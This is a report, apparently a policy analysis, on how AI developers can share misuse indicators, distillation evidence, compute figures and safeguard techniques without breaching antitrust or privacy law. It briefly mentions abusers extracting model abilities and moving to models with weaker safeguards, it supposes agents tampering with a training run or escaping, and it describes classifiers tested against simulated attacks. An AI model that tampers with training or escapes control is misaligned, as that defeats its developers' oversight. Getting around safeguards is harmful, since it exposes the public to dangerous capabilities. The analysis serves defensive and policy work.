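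By the end of a misuse investigation, the developer has a record of how the accounts behaved, where they connected from, how they paid, what they asked, who they claimed to be and how much they used the service. According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies share "account indicators, network origins, behavioral patterns, and hashed prompts". The last three are mostly technical, but "account indicators" could mean anything from a type of payment card to a customer's name.

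### From technical indicator to customer data

| Item in the record | How it helps another developer | What it can reveal about customers | Safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour pattern | It can look for the same behaviour | Almost nothing | A description |
| Hashed prompt | It can find the same text | Little, if an abuser wrote the text | A hash of the abuser's template |
| Network origin | It can check traffic from the same servers | An office address may identify a company | Only addresses the abuser controls |
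| Payment trail | It can link accounts that share a card | Who pays the bill | The type of card, or a hash of one tied to fraud |
| Identity | It can find the same person | Who the customer is | Confirmed abusers only |
| Volume of use | It can judge the size of a campaign | How much the customer needs | A warning sign without figures |
| Spending | Hardly at all | What the customer pays | None |

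A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same code, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Alibaba's campaign added one fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Hashed prompts could work against a campaign like that if the developers hashed the instruction by itself. They would help little against an abuser that reworded each request.

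Usage volume is harder to classify because developers need it to detect abuse. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price. One developer can pass this advice to another without revealing how much any customer uses.

A customer's identity, volume and spending are most revealing together. Suppose B learns that a bank buys 30 billion tokens a month from A for $90,000. B can then work out that the bank pays $3 per million tokens, which is a 40 percent discount if A's list price is $5. Without this information, B might have offered $2 to be sure of winning the contract. Now it can offer $2.90, which would cost the bank an extra $27,000 a month.

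One of Anthropic's cases from September shows how a company can share different parts of a record with different recipients. A studio in China had used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Anthropic published web domains, a network address and the names of apps that the studio controlled. It privately gave Apple and Google the details that concerned their app stores and told other AI developers how the studio had used their models, and none of these companies needed a list of Anthropic's customers.

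### What developers have shared about distillation

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about distillation. The report, which Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relied largely on unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies wanted to detect extraction attempts that broke their terms of service and identify who was behind them, but uncertainty about antitrust law limited what they shared.

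Two months later, Chris Meserole of the Forum told a House subcommittee on cybersecurity that members' "fairly conservative approach" meant they had not even discussed how to counter distillation. Just Security also quotes him as saying that the information needed to stop distillation is spread across many companies.

The April report and the testimony are compatible, because a company can send a rival a few suspicious network addresses without planning a joint response with it. In February Anthropic had already said that it was sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and the authorities. Its September report describes several warnings to rivals about particular abusers. Companies seem to be sharing this kind of information case by case, while general discussions of what to do about distillation have stalled.

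In his written testimony, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole asks for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and says that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the national security think tank FDD, describes a more specific concern, that work against distillation could lead companies to exchange large amounts of user data or information they use to set prices.

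The government has encouraged companies to share more but has not removed the legal risk. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed a centre where companies could exchange warnings, but in February 2026 an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said there was no timeline for it. In their September advisory, the agencies told AI companies to compare activity across developers and cloud platforms, but this does not change antitrust law.

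### Security and revenue

Stopping distillation protects the public from some dangers. Meserole explains that a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. A foreign government could use it to attack other countries, and if its makers release it openly, any criminal could use it too. According to Just Security, he also testified that distillation had helped cut the lead of American models over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

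Preventing unauthorised distillation also protects revenue. US officials have estimated that it costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to the Hindustan Times. Many Chinese models are cheap or free to run, so they can take customers from the companies whose models they copied. Those customers benefit from the lower prices, so an exchange that weakened cheap competitors might make them worse off, even if every company in it was sincerely worried about weapons.

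American antitrust law may give the commercial motive more weight than the safety motive. Public safety is hard to count as a benefit to competition, as the opening section explained, but courts do sometimes count preventing free-riding as one, because companies have less reason to invest in a product that others can copy at little cost. OpenAI used the same idea when it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work. But if companies justify the exchange this way, a court may treat it as a defence of profits and then ask whether they could have protected their investments separately.

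In testimony to the Senate in April, Toner (2026) suggested reducing the conflict by focusing efforts against distillation on measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and monitoring for misuse. A lawyer could turn this into a test by asking whether the developer would share the same information about a spy or a fraudster. The developer would probably share details of a network of fake accounts but would have no reason to share how many sales it had lost to a copied model.

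### Comparing complete customer lists

Companies could look for abusers who use several services by comparing all their customer accounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that company A has 1,000,000 accounts and company B has 600,000. They hash the email address on each account, exchange the complete lists of hashes and find 150,000 matches.

Each company now knows which 150,000 customers use both A and B, and that they make up 15 percent of A's customers and a quarter of B's. These customers can easily switch, so B might offer discounts only to them and raise the price for its other 450,000. A could do the same with its own customers. Or the two could quietly stop competing for the customers they share. All of this could happen even if hardly any of the 150,000 were abusers.

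If A instead sends B only the 400 accounts it has flagged for abuse, B learns about at most 400 of A's customers, or 0.04 percent of them. If 90 of those 400 also have accounts with B, B can investigate them. A learns nothing about B's customers unless B reports back.

Hashing the addresses doesn't make them anonymous. B can't simply reverse a hash, but it can hash every address on its own list and look for the same hashes on A's. The matching works this way, so hashing cannot hide a shared customer. B can also hash addresses from a marketing list or a leaked database, and an ordinary computer can try millions in a second. Many business addresses follow a pattern, such as first name and surname, so B could guess them from a staff directory. Mixing a secret word into each address before hashing stops outsiders from testing guesses, but A and B must both know the word to find matches, so B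 can still test its own.

### What private set intersection hides

Private set intersection is a group of methods for finding the entries two lists share without revealing the rest. In one well-known version, the lists' owners, A and B, use the same rule to turn each e-mail address into a number. A raises each of its numbers to a secret power, *a*, and sends the results to B, which raises them to its own secret power, *b*. They do the same with B's list, with B going first. At every step they divide by an agreed prime number and keep only the remainder, which makes the powers extremely hard to undo when the numbers are large.

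A shared customer ends up with the same number on both lists, because (*h*^*a*)^*b* = (*h*^*b*)^*a*. For example, suppose the customer's number is 3, A's secret power is 5, B's is 7, and the prime is 23. If A goes first, it calculates 3^5 = 243, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. B then raises 13 to the power 7, which leaves 9. If B goes first, it calculates 3^7 = 2,187, which leaves 2, and A then calculates 2^5 = 32, which also leaves 9. Since neither company knows the other's power, B can no longer test guesses against A's list by itself.

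With the complete lists, this method would reveal the 150,000 customers that A and B share, who are the ones each company would most like to know about. It would hide A's other 850,000 customers and B's other 450,000. Some versions reveal only the number of matches, but that still shows that a quarter of B's customers also use A. Most versions also reveal roughly how long each list is. The method can't detect false entries, so B could add 50,000 companies it hoped to win as customers and find out which of them already used A.

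The choice of which accounts to compare protects competition more than the encryption does. The method works better when A enters only its 400 flagged accounts and B alone sees the result. B then finds its 90 suspects without learning who the other 310 are, and A sees none of B's customers.

### From a warning to a joint refusal to serve

Each developer may normally decide for itself whom to ban. In 2025, for example, Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies without needing a rival's agreement. It is legally risky for rivals to decide together, because a joint refusal to deal with someone can be an illegal boycott.

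Two US Supreme Court decisions show the difference between sharing information about customers and agreeing on how to treat them. In 1925 the Court allowed cement makers to share information about building contractors who ordered the same cement from several suppliers under false pretences. The makers were protecting themselves from fraud, and the Court found no agreement about how they would treat those customers. In 1941 it ruled against a guild of dress manufacturers whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild argued that it was fighting piracy, but the Court said that even unlawful copying would not justify the manufacturers' combining to stop it.

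Distillation resembles both cases. Opening an account with a stolen card is fraud, and a warning about it looks much like the cement makers' warnings. But a company that distils a model is often a competitor making a copy, and an agreement to cut it off looks more like the guild's boycott. Later courts have been less willing to condemn every joint refusal automatically. They are most suspicious when the companies involved have market power or control something the target needs to compete, and frontier developers could well meet either condition.

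A shared list therefore becomes dangerous when the companies agree on what to do with it. They might agree openly, or connect the list to software that bans everyone on it. A court may also infer that B promised to ban the accounts if A asks a week later whether it has done so and complains that it hasn't. It is safer for A to send its evidence and not follow up. B can then investigate and make its own decision, and does not need to tell A what it decided.

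Developers should also be careful about agreeing on a definition of illicit distillation. If they define it as any use of a model's outputs to build a competing product, rather than as fraud involving stolen cards and fake identities, the definition would let the established companies decide together who may compete with them. It would cover even an American start-up that uses its own name and pays its bills.

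The Schiff–Banks bill would not fully settle this. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) says that AI companies could "coordinate defensive measures" against distillation by foreign adversaries, but also that the bill prohibits boycotts. A joint ban on a Chinese developer's accounts could count as either a defensive measure or a boycott. The bill's protection against distillation covers only China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, so it would not protect an agreement to cut off the American start-up.

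### Customers wrongly flagged

Even an accurate detector will flag many innocent people when abusers are rare. Suppose that 400 of A's 1,000,000 accounts are abusive. The detector finds 90 percent of them, or 360, and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, or about 1,000. Almost three quarters of the flagged accounts are then innocent. If A's staff review the flagged accounts and clear 96 percent of the innocent ones, about 40 innocent accounts remain on the list with the 360 abusive ones, or about 10 percent of the total.

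Some of these mistakes happen because thieves steal the keys that legitimate companies use to connect to AI models, so abuse may appear to come from the victim. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Others happen because proxy networks mix distillation with requests from unrelated customers. One such network, which Anthropic found in February, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

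If one developer wrongly bans a customer, the customer can go to another. If every developer acts on the same list, the customer may lose access to all the leading models on the same day without knowing where the accusation came from, or even that there was one. The American security agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An innocent company might then pay full price for worse answers and be unable to appeal because it was never banned.

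Developer A can reduce the harm by stating why it flagged each account and how sure it is, and by sending a correction to every recipient when it clears someone. Developer B should treat an entry as a reason to look more closely at the account. Anthropic, for example, can ask suspicious users to verify their identity before it bans them.

But checking takes time, and abusers move fast. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude was back within days of a ban. Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another American developer's best model, because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. A quick warning, even an uncertain one, would have helped that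 other developer. It could have started by temporarily limiting the suspicious accounts, which is easier to reverse than a ban.

### The separate limit of privacy law

An exchange that satisfies competition law can still violate a customer's privacy. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a hashed e-mail address is personal data if the company holding it can reasonably link it to a person, as B can for any customer it shares with A. Preventing fraud is a legitimate reason to use personal data under the regulation, but A may share only what is necessary and must consider the rights of the people concerned. Sending 400 flagged accounts would be much easier to justify than sending 1,000,000 mostly innocent ones.

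The United States has no general federal privacy law for companies. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what providers of communication services may disclose, but how far it covers conversations with a chatbot is uncertain. Where it applies, it usually forbids providers from disclosing the content of messages, except to protect their own rights or property. It is much less strict about giving names and account records to another private company.

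Privacy law and competition law make almost opposite parts of a misuse report sensitive. The text of a prompt may be the most private part, but it usually reveals little about the developer's business. A rival's sales staff would most like to have the customer's name and monthly usage, which may be less private. Developers therefore can't assume that removing the data one law protects will satisfy the other. The 2015 cybersecurity Act required companies, before they shared a warning about a threat, to remove personal information that they knew was not directly related to it.

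The prompts in a distillation campaign may come from the abuser's customers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One customer, an engineer working for a Chinese state-owned enterprise, had entered internal code and working login details from several companies, believing that only Moonshot's Kimi model would process them. If Anthropic had sent rivals the raw logs to prove its case, it would have given them those login details. Anthropic could have warned rivals just as well by describing how Moonshot forwarded the requests.

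## Compute use, cluster capacity and training runs

Figures on a developer's computing power, or compute, show a rival how many more customers the developer could take on and how soon it could finish its next model. Compute comes from specialised chips, which developers own or rent in clusters (large groups of linked chips that can work on one task).

An AI developer's supply of chips limits its output. Answering customers uses chip time, and training a new model can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. When chips are scarce, a developer has to divide them between serving current customers and training the models it wants to sell next year.

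Suppose a bank that buys from developer B threatens to move to developer A unless B cuts its price by 20 percent. If B knows that A's chips are in constant use and that A will get no more until the autumn, B can refuse, because A doesn't have the capacity to serve the bank. Without that information, B would normally have to take the threat seriously.

### The smart card chip cartel

Makers of chips for SIM cards, bank cards and passports used each other's capacity figures in this way. The European Commission's *Case AT.39574* (2014) describes how Infineon, Philips, Renesas and Samsung talked in pairs about prices, customers and production capacity between 2003 and 2005, while prices were falling.

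The General Court's *Infineon Technologies v Commission* (2016) quotes a Samsung employee's notes of a meeting with Infineon on 24 September 2003. According to the notes, factories were running at 90 percent of capacity and there would be no extra capacity in 2004. Five weeks later, a Renesas employee learned by phone that Samsung had forecast demand badly and had no extra capacity either. The same day, his colleagues suggested that Renesas consider raising prices, or at least keeping them high, where it competed with Samsung. One of them warned that Infineon could still supply those customers. Somebody suggested checking Infineon's capacity too, and was told that a dinner with Infineon was planned for that Thursday.

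According to the European Commission, a supplier could use a rival's capacity figures to judge whether it could raise prices to particular customers. It could do so if the rival was unable to meet all its demand, because those customers had nowhere else to go, but not if the rival had plenty of spare capacity. Combined with details of the production process, the figures also showed roughly what the rival's chips cost to make, and so the lowest price it could afford to charge.

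The same calculation works for AI. Suppose a chip costs A $3 an hour to run and can produce 3 million tokens an hour for customers. If A's chips are busy half the time, a million tokens cost A $2. If they are busy three quarters of the time, the cost falls to $1.33. A rival that learns how busy A's chips are can therefore estimate how far A could cut its prices.

The Commission imposed fines of about €138 million. Renesas, which had reported the cartel, paid nothing. Infineon fought its fine for six years. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-758/14 RENV Infineon Technologies AG v Commission* (2020) found that ten of Infineon's eleven alleged contacts with competitors had been anticompetitive. The court cut the fine from €82.8 million to €76.9 million because Infineon had taken part in so few of the cartel's 41 contacts.

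The suppliers had also discussed future prices, and in 2016 the General Court left open whether exchanging the capacity figures alone would have been a violation by object. *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921) has the same limitation, because the exchange among hardwood makers that the U.S. Supreme Court condemned covered prices and the names of buyers as well as production and stocks. Developers that shared compute figures and never mentioned prices would have a better defence than either group. They would still be taking a risk in Europe, where the Commission's guidelines list exchanges of current and future capacity among those that have counted as restrictions by object.

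### Why a safety exchange might need compute figures

Training compute roughly predicts how capable a model will be, and a developer can calculate it before there is a model to test. This is why California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act both use compute thresholds to decide which developers or models face extra duties. Developers could adopt a similar rule among themselves and run extra tests on any model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

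Compute records could also help prove that a developer is keeping a promise to pause. According to Lawfare, Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, so an inspector who knew where a developer's chips were and what they were being used for could check such a promise.

Developers might also want to report what share of their compute goes to safety research, or how much compute a group of escaped agents used. Neither report needs exact totals. For example, a 5 percent share reveals nothing about a developer's size unless the developer also says how many chips that is.

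### Calculating the size of a training run

The size of a training run is the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) that the chips perform:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in use. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

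Suppose A trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent utilisation. The cluster performs 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second. The run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, so it uses about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. It passes the European threshold of 10^25 on its third day and California's threshold of 10^26 after 29 days.

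A rival can turn the formula round to find the finishing date:

time = training compute ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

If B knows that A started training on 1 March and is aiming for 3.1 × 10^26 operations, it can divide this total by 4 × 10^19 operations per second to get about 7.8 million seconds, or 90 days. Training should therefore end around 30 May. A will then need some weeks to test the model and add safeguards, and B can estimate that time from A's earlier launches.

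B may not even need the start date. Suppose A warns B that an agent tampered with the training run and that A stopped the run after 2 × 10^26 operations. B can work out that about 1.1 × 10^26 remain, which will take the cluster another 32 days once A restarts the run. The warning would be just as useful without the number of operations.

### Parameters and tokens

B can also estimate the total from the amount of training data and the model's number of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts. A common rule of thumb is that training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process, and about four more to calculate how the parameter should change.

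A model with 2 trillion parameters and 26 trillion training tokens would therefore need 6 × (2 × 10^12) × (2.6 × 10^13), or about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If A mentioned both numbers in a warning about poisoned training data, B could calculate the compute target for A's run.

The rule works well for models that use all their parameters on every token. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure Meta published.

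Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the rule works only if it counts just the parameters in use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token. The rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for the parameters in use, well below the European threshold, but about 6 × 10^25 for all of them, well above it. A rival that knew only the total could overestimate the training compute by a factor of 18.

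The rule also leaves out most of the compute used after the main training phase. Developers now improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Generating these attempts takes additional compute, depending on their number and length. For a model with a lot of this training, the rule can greatly underestimate the total.

### What outsiders can estimate

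The number of chips in a cluster is hard to keep secret, because a large data centre is visible from space. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers combine satellite images with building permits and company statements. They count the cooling units outside a building and estimate how much heat these can remove, which shows how much power the computers inside can use. They then estimate the number of chips from the power and the likely type of chip.

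For many types of chip, Epoch AI assumes that all the equipment together needs 1.74 times as much power as the chips alone. If A's site can supply 174 megawatts to its computers and each chip uses 1,000 watts, the site holds about 174,000,000 ÷ 1,740 = 100,000 chips. B could estimate A's cluster size this way without speaking to A.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives estimates for the biggest sites as of November, along with their planned final sizes.

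| Data centre | Power for computing now | Planned | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW | 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | – | – |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The largest planned site is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which is planned to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI also estimates that a site costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power to build and equip. At that rate, New Carlisle as it stands has cost about $39 billion. Outsiders also estimate the training compute of individual models. OpenAI never published the figure for GPT-4, its leading model in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

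These estimates are rough. About 80 percent of the power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI compute, but the share could be anywhere from 30 to 78 percent.

These figures also omit much of what a competitor would most like to know. They show how much power a site can use, which may be more than it actually uses. A site can run many jobs at once, so its size does not reveal how its owner divides the chips between training and serving customers. Satellites also cannot measure utilisation, which depends on the developer's software. A rival that watches data centres being built will still miss future capacity that a developer has reserved by contract in another company's building.

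AI companies rent much of their compute, and Epoch AI says the arrangements for a given data centre are often secret, so outsiders often don't know who is using it. The owner may be the user's competitor. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. ProMarket has questioned whether competition may suffer when one developer supplies a rival with something as important as compute. SpaceXAI must know at least how much capacity it rents to Anthropic and for how long, so its staff who run the data centre should not pass this on to colleagues who price Grok.

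Developers that build a data centre together need to share some of their plans. In *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, a comment to the US antitrust agencies, Abbott (2026) argues that the agencies should normally leave such projects alone because more capacity means more output. But he would not protect exchanges of sensitive information that the project doesn't need. Under his approach, two developers could tell each other how much power each wants at the shared site, but not how many chips each has elsewhere.

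Figures on existing clusters go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the largest data centre a year ago had less than a third of the capacity of today's largest, so a developer reveals little by describing a cluster it used two years ago.

### How much a private figure adds

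The value of a private figure depends on how much it narrows the public estimate. Suppose again that B knows A's start date, 1 March, and its target of 3.1 × 10^26 operations. From public sources, B knows the number of chips to within a factor of 1.4, and it guesses that utilisation is between 30 and 50 percent.

| What A tells B | When B expects training to end |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 April to 16 August |
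| The exact number of chips | 12 May to 29 June |
| The number of chips and the utilisation | About 30 May |

Without information from A, B has a window of almost 17 weeks, which is of little use for planning a sales campaign. Knowing the number of chips narrows the window to seven weeks, and also knowing the utilisation figure removes most of the remaining uncertainty. Utilisation is one of the few parts of the calculation that B cannot look up, though engineers may think of it as a harmless technical detail. It also shows how efficient A's software is, which affects A's costs.

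### A notice, a range or an exact figure

If the purpose is to trigger extra tests, the other developers usually need to know only whether a run is above the threshold. The next table shows what B could learn from more precise reports of the size of A's run. It assumes the worst case for A, in which B already knows the start date, the number of chips and the utilisation.

| A's report | When B expects training to end | What safety researchers gain |
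|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 operations | 30 March or later | They know the extra tests apply |
| Between 10^26 and 10^27 | 30 March to 15 December | A rough idea of the model's size |
| Between 3 and 4 × 10^26 | 27 May to 25 June | A closer comparison with earlier models |
| 3.1 × 10^26 | About 30 May | An exact comparison |

A yes-or-no notice reveals the least if A times it carefully. If A sends it on the day the run passes 10^26 operations, a rival that knows the cluster can count back 29 days to find the start date. A could avoid this by reporting once every six months whether any of its runs passed the threshold.

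A wide range is almost as safe. It may help researchers tell whether a new model is slightly larger than the last one or ten times larger. The narrow range and the exact figure both let B predict the end of training to within about a month, and neither is needed to decide whether a model needs more tests. Researchers who study how dangerous abilities grow with compute need exact figures, but they can usually work with models already on sale.

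A notice gives no reason to believe that it is true. To verify a pause, someone other than a competitor should see the exact figures. Suppose the developers have promised to train nothing above 10^26 operations. A's cluster could finish a forbidden run in 29 days, so an inspector who came every three months could miss it, but one who came every two weeks would probably find it under way. The inspector would need a complete list of A's clusters, including rented ones, because A could otherwise train the model on a cluster that wasn't listed. The inspector would need to tell B only whether A has kept its promise.

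Using an inspector does not automatically solve the legal problem, because the European Commission treats information that passes between competitors through a third party much like information they exchange directly. If the inspector told B how many of A's chips were idle, and A could reasonably have foreseen this and accepted the risk, both developers could be liable, and in some circumstances the inspector could be too.

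### What the AI Act requires developers to tell the Commission

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must then test the model for such risks, reduce them and protect the model against theft.

Since companies plan large runs well in advance, the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission may fall before training starts. The notice must include the information that shows the model meets the threshold, and the developer may argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines accept estimates of training compute based either on the chips used and how long they run or on the number of parameters and training tokens.

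Through this notice and the technical documents it can request, the Commission may receive many of the figures that a developer should keep from its rivals. The Commission can use A's finishing date to prepare for a dangerous model, but it does not sell AI models, so it would not use the date to sign up customers before the launch or adjust prices. The Act also requires officials to protect confidential business information.

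The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. An entry shows customers and rivals only that the model is classified as having systemic risk. This reveals little about a model already on sale, and frontier models have been so far above 10^25 operations for some time that few people would be surprised to see one listed. An entry for a model nobody had heard of would reveal much more.

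A and B may have a legitimate reason to compare figures, for example if both want the European Commission to raise the threshold. The Commission discusses a similar case, in which companies lobby together over environmental rules. They may exchange historical information about their existing products if it does not reveal their market strategies, but they run a legal risk once they discuss products in development. By analogy, A and B could compare the training compute of models they released a year ago. Each should separately give the Commission the figures for its next model.

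## Safeguard techniques and their weaknesses

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from causing harm. A good safeguard technique can be worth a lot to its inventor, but sharing it usually carries less legal risk for developers than sharing a launch date or a compute figure. The risk rises sharply when developers tell each other how strict they intend to be.

### The layers of a safeguard system

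Developers combine several safeguards because each sometimes fails. In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for turning down dangerous requests and answering the rest. Classifiers check each request before the model answers it, and each answer before the user sees it. A classifier scores how likely a text is to be harmful and blocks it if the score passes a threshold the developer chose. Developers also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across many requests, and can restrict their riskiest models to vetted customers.

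Suppose refusal training lets through one dangerous request in 10, and the classifiers on requests and answers each miss one in 20. If the layers fail independently, one dangerous request in 4,000 (1/10 × 1/20 × 1/20) gets a harmful answer. The true figure will usually be higher, because a request that gets past one layer is more likely to get past the next.

Developers can also relax one safeguard for customers who have passed another. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a three-tier access programme for security professionals, expanded on 6 October, in which customers who qualify get "reduced blocking classifiers".

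| Layer | What developers have published | What they usually keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Papers on the methods, and some of the rules that models should follow | The training examples and how much weight each kind gets |
| Classifiers | How to build them, and some complete classifiers | Current thresholds and known blind spots |
| Account monitoring | Cases of abuse, in threat reports | The rules that trigger an alert |
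| Limited access | Who may apply | Who has applied, and whom the developer turned down |

A paper Anthropic published in early 2025 shows how much of a method can be public. Its researchers wrote plain-language rules for what a model may and may not discuss, and had Claude turn them into a large set of example requests and answers. They trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. In a test with 10,000 simulated attacks, the classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. A competent rival could build something similar from the paper, though it would not know which examples and thresholds Anthropic uses today. Meta has gone further and released its Llama Guard classifiers for anyone to download.

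### Trade secrets and competitive sensitivity

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The owner can sue someone who steals it, but may also sell it or give it away.

If company A gives company B the recipe for its best classifier, A loses an advantage that it paid for. Both companies' customers probably gain, because B's product improves and neither company learns what the other will do next. The recipe is a trade secret, but it is usually not competitively sensitive.

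Suppose A tells B that it will loosen its classifier for security firms in March. B's engineers learn nothing from this, but B, whose own classifier annoys the same customers, now knows it can wait until March before doing anything about it. A list of the firms allowed to use A's looser version would be both a trade secret and competitively sensitive.

A lawyer who stops a researcher from explaining a classifier may therefore be protecting the company's property rather than obeying competition law. Companies can solve the property problem with a contract, such as a licence that lets B use the recipe only for safety, but that wouldn't make it safe for A to reveal its plans for March.

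### The German carmakers and their small tanks

The European Commission's leading case on this distinction concerns diesel cars. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and contribute to smog. Carmakers reduce these emissions by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. More AdBlue can clean the exhaust more thoroughly, but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

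The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), the Polish text of the decision's official summary, describes how Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small AdBlue tanks that would last for 10,000 kilometres. For most carmakers this meant a tank of 8 to 10 litres. The three also told each other the tank size, range and assumed average AdBlue consumption of various models.

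An AdBlue tank of 8 to 10 litres with a range of 10,000 kilometres implies consumption of 0.8 to 1.0 litres per 1,000 kilometres, which indicates how thoroughly a carmaker planned to clean the exhaust. A carmaker that planned to use 1.5 litres per 1,000 kilometres would have needed a 15-litre tank for the same range. The companies knew that using more AdBlue could, in some real driving conditions, clean the exhaust better than the law required, and they signalled to each other that they would not aim to do so.

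CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations* reprints the Commission's English announcement, which calls cleaning exhaust beyond the legal requirement "over-fulfilment". The companies had the technology for it but avoided competing on it. They exchanged figures and agreed on tank sizes, which removed the uncertainty about what each would do. The Commission treated this as a restriction by object, so it did not have to prove that any car was dirtier as a result.

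That would have been hard to prove, because the tanks in the companies' cars stayed much larger than the ones they had discussed. At a meeting on 1 October 2014, the companies confirmed that they could not agree on a uniform size, and the Commission dated the end of the infringement to that meeting. BMW Group pointed out that it had installed two tanks in most of its vehicles and added another kind of catalytic converter. It had said earlier, in its *Statement on European Commission's ongoing antitrust proceedings*, that the smaller tanks had depended on having enough places to refill them, and that the German industry association had explained this publicly at a conference in Brussels in June 2009.

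The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing, because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission took 20 percent off every fine because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, without any coordination of prices, costs or quantities.

All three companies admitted their part and settled, so the Commission's reasoning was tested less than it would have been in a contested case. The Commission dropped a related charge about filters for petrol cars because it lacked evidence. It also found no sign that the companies had worked together on the illegal software that cheated emissions tests, which was a separate scandal.

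### What the carmakers could share

On the day of the decision, the head of the Commission's competition department sent a letter listing eight other kinds of cooperation between the carmakers that it saw no reason to investigate further. The first two columns of the table summarise the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). The third gives what may be the nearest equivalent for AI safeguards.

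| Cooperation between the carmakers | Why the department did not object | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Developing software that controls the AdBlue dose | Each carmaker entered its own data for each model | Shared classifier code, with separate thresholds |
| Focusing joint work on liquid systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies | Joint research on one type of classifier |
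| A standard filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump | A standard format for reporting flaws |
| Specifications for parts | They set minimum requirements, and each carmaker could demand more | Minimum tests for a classifier |
| Quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could supply every diesel car that used it | Quality standards for test questions |
| Discussing how to warn drivers to refill | Customers did not seem to choose a car for its warnings | Similar wording when a model refuses |
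| Planning a refill network | The carmakers could share demand data only if it was anonymous and combined | A combined estimate of the need for outside testers |
| A joint position on future laws | They could use it only to influence legislation | A joint comment on a bill |

The dosing software is the closest match. The carmakers could write it together because each decided separately how its own cars would use it. Similarly, A and B could build a classifier together if each chose its own threshold and kept it secret.

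Customers' preferences also matter. Carmakers could discuss the refill warnings because buyers hardly cared about them. Customers notice every day how often a model refuses harmless requests, so developers should expect less tolerance if they discuss refusal rates. The letter gives the department's views on one case and is not a Commission decision, but few official documents sort technical cooperation between rivals in such detail.

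### The American smog-control case

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution-control equipment and in buying patents on it, according to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (C.D. Cal. 1970). *Time* noted that the federal government had itself encouraged the companies to work together on such devices. Similar encouragement from security agencies may not protect AI developers from antitrust suits if they share information.

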